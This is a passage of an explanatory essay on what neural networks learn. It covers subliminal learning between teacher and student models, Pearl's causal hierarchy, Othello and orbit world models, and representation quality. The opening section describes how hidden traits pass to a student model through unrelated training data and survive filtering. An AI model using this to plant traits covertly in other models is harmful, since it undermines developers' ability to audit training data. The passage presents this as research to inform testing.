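where gⱼ(x) is the derivative of the output with respect to parameter j, as in the fixed-feature approximation. With half the squared error as the loss, one step towards the teacher's output changes the student's parameter j by ηsgⱼ(x). Multiplying each of these changes by δⱼ and adding them up gives ηs², which is never negative. The student therefore moves at least partly in the teacher's direction unless s is zero, whatever the input was about. If δ came from a gradient step on examples of the trait, the student's loss on those examples falls too, though it has never seen them.

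Suppose the teacher and student are both linear models of the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the trait is a high output for the input (0, 1). Both start with weights (1, 1), and the teacher's weights then change to (1, 2). For the unrelated input (3, 1), the teacher outputs 5 and the student outputs 4. One training step towards the teacher's output on that input, with a learning rate of 0.1, changes the student's weights to (1.3, 1.1), which raises its output for (0, 1) from 1 to 1.1.

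A student that starts at (2, 1) also gives 1 for the input (0, 1). But it gives 7 for (3, 1), so training on the teacher's answer of 5 moves it to (1.4, 0.8), and its output for (0, 1) falls to 0.8. Most of the difference it corrects is unrelated to the trait. In a deep network the derivatives differ too, because hidden units in the same position in two networks have no particular relation to each other. The argument therefore requires a shared starting point. It also covers only a small step on exact outputs, whereas students in the number experiments take many steps on sampled tokens.

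In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much the shared starting point matters. They fine-tuned many pairs of small Pythia language models (160 million parameters each) on number sequences. The table shows the number of runs in which the student was more likely to name the teacher's animal than any control student was. The gain is the increase over a matched control.

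| What teacher and student share | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial random weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not initial random weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Only the first row meets the condition of the gradient argument, and it has by far the largest effect. The other rows still have many more successes than chance would produce, so a shared start makes transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. The medians overstate the effect in the weaker cases because they leave out every run that failed to beat the controls.

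Some of the signal is in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that occurred with the same frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. In Pythia models, 40–92% of the transfer survived, but only 5–36% did in OLMo models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which shuffling the numbers destroyed the effect, so how the trait is encoded seems to depend on the model.

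*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes work by Blank and colleagues that helps explain how the student acquires the trait. Adding a fixed vector to the hidden activity reproduced much of the effect of the teacher's instruction, and the student learned a vector pointing in a similar direction. The paper cautions that a student which names owls more often may have learned the concept of owls rather than a preference for them. The effect can also be broader than the teacher's trait, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that students often become more likely to name similar traits.

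Removing mentions of the animal from the data doesn't prevent this. A developer who trains a student model on another model's answers needs to know which model wrote them and what that model started from, and has to test the student for traits that no training example mentions.

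## Whether fitting a curve can amount to learning how things work

In a 2018 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, Judea Pearl dismissed deep learning as curve fitting. He said he was very impressed by how many problems fitting had solved, but argued that a machine can't answer a causal question such as "What if we ban cigarettes?" from associations alone.

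In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl sorts questions into three levels:

1. Association: what does seeing one thing tell us about another, such as a symptom about a disease?
2. Intervention: what would happen if someone did something, such as doubling a price?
3. Counterfactuals: what would have happened if someone had acted differently?

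Answering a question at one level takes information from that level or a higher one. Pearl puts neural networks on the first level because training optimises some property of observed data. He argues that a different loss or better protection against overfitting doesn't change this, because neither adds anything from outside the data.

### Seeing and doing

Suppose half of the patients with a disease have severe cases. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones, and patients recover at the following rates.

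| | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 40% | 50% |
| Mild | 80% | 90% |

Suppose half of all patients have a severe case, and treatment raises the chance of recovery from 40% to 50% for them and from 80% to 90% for everyone else. If 80% of treated patients are severe but only 20% of untreated patients are, then 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58% of the treated recover, compared with 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 80% = 72% of the untreated. A model whose only input is whether a patient was treated can fit these two recovery rates perfectly, and its predictions will make the treatment look harmful. But 70% of patients would recover if doctors treated everyone, and 60% if they treated no one.

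The fitted numbers are right for some purposes. An insurer who knows only that a patient had the treatment should expect a 58% chance of recovery. But the same numbers are wrong for deciding whom to treat, and data from a million more patients would only make the 58% and 72% more precise. The fit depends on the doctors' current habits, so treating everyone would be a distribution shift.

If the hospital records severity, there is a formula for the effect of an intervention:

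P(recovery | do(treat)) = Σ P(recovery | treat, z) × P(z)

The sum is over the severity levels z, and "do" marks an action rather than an observation. The sum gives the correct result, 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%. Pearl grants that deep learning excels at estimating the quantities in such formulas. The formula itself depends on the assumption that severity influences both treatment and recovery, and that treatment doesn't influence severity.

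We can't confirm this from the data. Suppose instead that the doctors had treated patients by coin flip, and that "severe" described their condition a week later. Because of a side effect, 80% of the treated patients became severe, compared with 20% of the untreated. The hospital's records would contain exactly the same proportions of every kind of patient, but the treatment would actually lower recovery from 72% to 58%. No method that uses only the records can determine which situation produced them.

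Even a randomised trial can leave counterfactual questions unanswered. Suppose 70% of treated patients and 60% of untreated patients recover in a trial. For a treated patient who recovered, the chance that they would have recovered without treatment could be anywhere from 43% to 86%, and repeating the trial wouldn't narrow that range.

Pearl's argument limits what certain data can establish, not fitting as such. If a coin flip decides who gets the treatment in the original example, the same model, fitted the same way, predicts 70% and 60%. Pearl accepts randomised trials as a source of knowledge about interventions.

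The term "curve fitting" describes how people train a model without specifying what the model computes. *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators* argues that neural networks are just function approximators, but acknowledges that functions are general enough to include an agent. A program that simulates planets using Newton's laws also computes a function.

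### Dense data instead of rules

One reply to Pearl is that prediction often doesn't require knowing how things work. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, argue that both brains and artificial networks succeed by fitting enormous numbers of examples. If the examples cover the world densely enough, nearly every new case lies between old ones, so interpolation is enough to predict it.

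A network with about 180,600 weights trained on 10,000 noisy points from a sine wave, with inputs between −5 and 5. It predicted new points in that range as well as the true formula did, but failed on inputs from −15 to −5 and from 5 to 15. A second network learned to continue a wave from its first half. It trained on frequencies from 2.5 to 4.5 cycles per second, excluding exactly 3 and 4. It succeeded at 3 and 4, but not at 1, 2, 5 or 6.

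They then changed the curve so that it was still a sine wave in the middle but followed a random walk outside that range. After training on 30,000 points from the whole range, the first network predicted new points well throughout. Someone who had found the sine rule in the middle and trusted it elsewhere would have been badly wrong.

This is a good argument against assuming that a simple rule must exist. It is less clear that "interpolation" explains the successes in complicated tasks. Hasson and colleagues describe a face-recognition network trained on 200 million images of eight million people, and they say faces vary along more than 100 dimensions. Splitting each dimension in half gives more than 10³⁰ regions, so almost all of them contain no training image. The network must therefore apply what it learns from some faces to very different ones. It interpolates between representations,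 and the hard part is forming a representation in which the right faces are neighbours. Hasson and colleagues do list a structured world and a suitable training objective among the conditions for success.

Dense sampling also doesn't remove the problem of causes. In the treatment example, a direct fit correctly predicts what each kind of patient can expect with and without treatment if the inputs include severity and the hospital has plenty of patients in all four groups. If severity is missing, the fit converges to 58% and 72%.

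### Whether training finds programs

Other researchers think that training does find rules, or something close to short programs. They start from Ray Solomonoff's 1960s idea of an ideal learner, which considers every program that could have produced the observations and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can do this exactly, but gradient descent may reach similar solutions.

The modular-addition circuit is the clearest evidence, since the network replaced a memorised table with a method. Image networks provide some further evidence. In 2020, Olah and colleagues found that a network called InceptionV1 recognises cars by combining detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies, which in turn combine simpler detectors. Many categories share the simpler detectors, much as different parts of a program call the same subroutine.

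These examples show that training can produce such solutions, but not how often it does, because people can only recognise a program in a network they have managed to decode. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites contrary evidence from two 2024 analyses, one of a network trained on a board game and one of language models doing arithmetic. In both cases, researchers found a collection of separate rules of thumb rather than an algorithm.

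Even a learner that always found the shortest program could get causes wrong. One program for the hospital records flips a coin to set severity, then assigns treatment with a probability of 80% or 20%, depending on severity. Another flips a coin to assign treatment, then sets severity with the same probabilities, depending on treatment. Both then use the same table to determine recovery. The programs are equally long and produce the same records, so a preference for short programs doesn't favour either one, but they imply different answers about whether the treatment helps.

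### Causal knowledge in the training text

A language model can also learn from experiments, because people write down their results. If a medical journal reports that 70% of treated patients and 60% of untreated patients recovered in a randomised trial, a model can learn those numbers by predicting the next word. Its training text also includes explicit statements about what causes what.

Pearl now accepts this point. *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, a forum post, quotes him as saying that ChatGPT and GPT-4 made him rethink his proof, because he hadn't considered that the training text might contain causal information. He told Amstat News (2023) that one can learn a lot of causal information from books, but that humans still differ because they have an innate causal model and keep updating it.

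Wu and Yu, in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, go further by arguing that models like GPT-4 refute Pearl's criticism of AI, although his formal theory remains useful for building systems that reason about causes. These models do not seem to refute the hierarchy itself, which always allowed a learner with second-level information, such as a report of a trial, to answer second-level questions. They do undermine the premise that their training data consist of passive observations.

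These sources contain little direct evidence that language models can answer causal questions. On Microsoft's podcast *AI Frontiers*, a causality researcher recalls expecting ChatGPT to fail when he asked whether smoking causes lung cancer and then whether lung cancer causes smoking. It got both right, but the training text must contain that fact thousands of times, so the model could have answered by recall. A more informative test would present the hospital example twice, with invented names and the same proportions, but with severity coming before treatment in one version and after it in the other. Only a model that took account of the order would recommend treatment in one version and advise against it in the other.

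Pearl has also considered a broader version of this reply, which holds that human knowledge must have come from observation, through the senses, culture or evolution, so a machine with enough data should be able to repeat the process. In *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research* (2021), he grants that this may be a valid account of evolution but calls it a bad research strategy. Evolution is slow, and in an emergency such as the early COVID-19 pandemic people had to interpret sparse, unreliable data using models they already had. One could add that animals and children also act and see what happens, which gives them second-level data from the start.

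### The Othello board

The general arguments do not settle what a network learns when it has only sequences to predict. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) examines this with Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A new disc flips any opposing discs that it encloses in a line. The network was trained only on lists of moves such as "A4", without being given the board or the rules, and it learned to predict legal next moves. There are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them all.

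Which moves are legal depends on the colours of the discs, and later moves can flip a disc several times. Neither the list of moves nor the labels state the colours, but the network's hidden activity encodes the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) studies the same network and notes that its training games consist of random legal moves. The random moves matter for Pearl's argument because they are like coin flips in a trial, so no player's plan influences both a move and what follows it.

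Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the study with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without supervision, and the features were very similar across models.

Information about the board is therefore present, but a probe can't establish how much the network relies on it. Vafa and colleagues tested whether networks trained on Othello use the board when they learn something new. They gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned a network on 100 labelled move sequences, and repeated this with 100 different labellings. A network that uses the board should treat two sequences alike if they lead to the same board, and should often treat them differently if they don't. The table gives scores for both, where 0 is uninformative and 1 is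 perfect. Mamba is a newer kind of network that reads a sequence step by step.

| Network | Same board, same answer | Different boards, different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no Othello training | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, after Othello training | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba, no Othello training | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| Mamba, after Othello training | 0.68 | 0.73 |

Learning to play made Mamba much more consistent, but it did not improve the transformer's consistency and made it worse at telling boards apart. Vafa and colleagues found a likely reason, which is that the networks tended to group together different boards that have the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the board itself, it often produced a board with some squares wrong but the same legal moves as the real one.

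The two sets of results are compatible. A probe that reads each square correctly 99% of the time gets all 64 right on only about 53% of boards, if its errors are independent. More importantly, the loss rewards tracking the board only as far as that helps predict the next move. A transformer has access to all the earlier moves at each step, so it may never need to keep a complete and accurate board. Networks that scored better on this test also did better when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned them on other tasks about the board, such as deciding which player had more discs.

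### Planets without gravity

Vafa and colleagues also tried a harder case, training a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position in ten million simulated solar systems. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect, and were far better than repeating each planet's last position.

Predicting a path this well doesn't require any knowledge of gravity. For a planet on a circular orbit, with the sun at the origin,

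next position = 2 cos(φ) × current position − previous position

where φ is the angle the planet covers in each step. A network can work out φ from earlier positions. The formula contains no masses or forces, and for circular orbits it would work equally well under a different law of gravity. Its limits appear when something interferes. If the sun suddenly lost half its mass, the planet would leave and never come back, but the formula would keep it on its circle.

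Vafa and colleagues tested whether their network had gone beyond this kind of continuation by fine-tuning it to output forces. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on forces from thousands of other systems and searched for a short formula that matched its predictions. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples, one of which was cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The same search recovered Newton's law every time when applied to a model that had the true masses and positions.

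The strange formulas are probably a program's best summary of predictions that follow no simple law, rather than laws that the network computes. A planet's path doesn't reveal its mass, because light and heavy planets at the same distance from the sun accelerate towards it equally. To make the test fair, Vafa and colleagues included two known forces from each test system in the training data, so that the network only had to get the effect of distance right.

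*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the network received its inputs. Vafa and colleagues had rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 values and given every value its own arbitrary code, so the network had to learn which values were close together. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could hardly compute forces. Liu and colleagues used the coordinates directly and added noise to the inputs during training so that small errors wouldn't build up when the network continued an orbit. They then varied how many past positions the network received and used linear probes to look for the force and the dimensions of the elliptical orbit.

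| Past positions visible | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the network represents the ellipse, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton. With two, it represents the force. The reason is visible in a standard approximation for a short time step Δt:

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + Δt² × acceleration

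The first two terms only add and subtract the inputs. The network has no other information, so it has to compute the acceleration, which is proportional to the force.

Curve fitting can produce either representation, since Liu and colleagues fitted both networks to the same kind of data with the same loss, although they describe the two-position network as abandoning curve fitting. The representations differed because people restricted one network to two positions, which they already knew was all Newton's mechanics needs. Minimizing the loss alone wouldn't have led to that restriction, because the network given more positions predicted orbits more accurately.

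It is also unclear how much of Newton's law of gravitation the restricted network learned. Every simulated sun had the same mass, so the force was always the same function of the planet's position, and the training data had no examples of how it changes with the sun's mass. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that represents forces would handle radically new situations better.

### The same picture from two networks

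The orbit networks differ in both their predictions and their representations, whereas *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks whose outputs match on every input. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel produces a picture, in one case a skull. Each hidden unit's values across the pixels also form a picture, which lets people see how the network builds up the image.

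One network that draws a skull came from Picbreeder, an experiment in which networks evolved through an open-ended search with no fixed target. Kumar and colleagues trained other networks by stochastic gradient descent to draw the same skull, but the pictures formed by their hidden units were very different. The evolved network had something close to what the researchers call a unified factored representation, in which each regularity has one mechanism and independent properties have separate ones. The trained networks had a fractured entangled representation, which splits one concept among several mechanisms and mixes unrelated concepts together.

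Two networks can draw identical pictures of a symmetrical face in different ways. One computes each pixel's distance from the centre line and places an eye at distance 1. The other draws the left and right eyes with separate units. If someone changes the weight that sets the position of an eye, both eyes move in the first network but only one moves in the second.

The two networks give the same output for every possible input, so no test of outputs can distinguish them. The difference matters when training continues, because the second network has to learn any change to the eyes twice. Kumar and colleagues suspect that it also matters in large models wherever training examples are scarce, because a principle learned in one area may not apply in the next. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) links this to Pearl's hierarchy, noting that two representations can match on all observations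 but differ on interventions.

That is plausible, but the networks in the experiment are very different from a language model. Kumar and colleagues call their picture-drawing networks an analogy and say they don't want to imply that gradient descent always fractures representations. The modular-addition network is a counterexample, since it applied the same few waves to every pair of numbers. The comparison also favours evolution somewhat, because the target was a picture that evolution had already produced with a tidy network.

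### Open problems in mathematics

In the 2018 interview, Pearl said the next step beyond curve fitting would be a robot scientist that could plan experiments and find new answers to open scientific questions. AI systems built on language models have since solved some open mathematical problems. A system can't get a solution by repeating its training text if nobody had written that solution down, so these results are strong evidence that such systems can do more than recall or lightly rearrange what people have written.

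Systems that write proofs are weaker evidence about what fitting labelled examples can do, because developers also train them by reinforcement. Suppose a model finds a valid proof once in a thousand attempts. In five thousand independent attempts, it has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one. If a reliable checker scores the attempts, training can make proofs of that kind more likely. The checker supplies information that the labels didn't contain. In Pearl's terms, the model acts and learns the consequences, although its actions are only steps in a proof.

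Mathematics also avoids the difficulty in the hospital example, where the effect of a treatment depends on facts that the records may not contain. The validity of a proof doesn't depend on who chose the problem or why. To test how much of a model's mathematical ability came from fitting, researchers could give it the same problems before and after reinforcement learning, with the same large number of attempts. If the earlier model also finds proofs, but much more rarely, then it could already find them after fitting alone.
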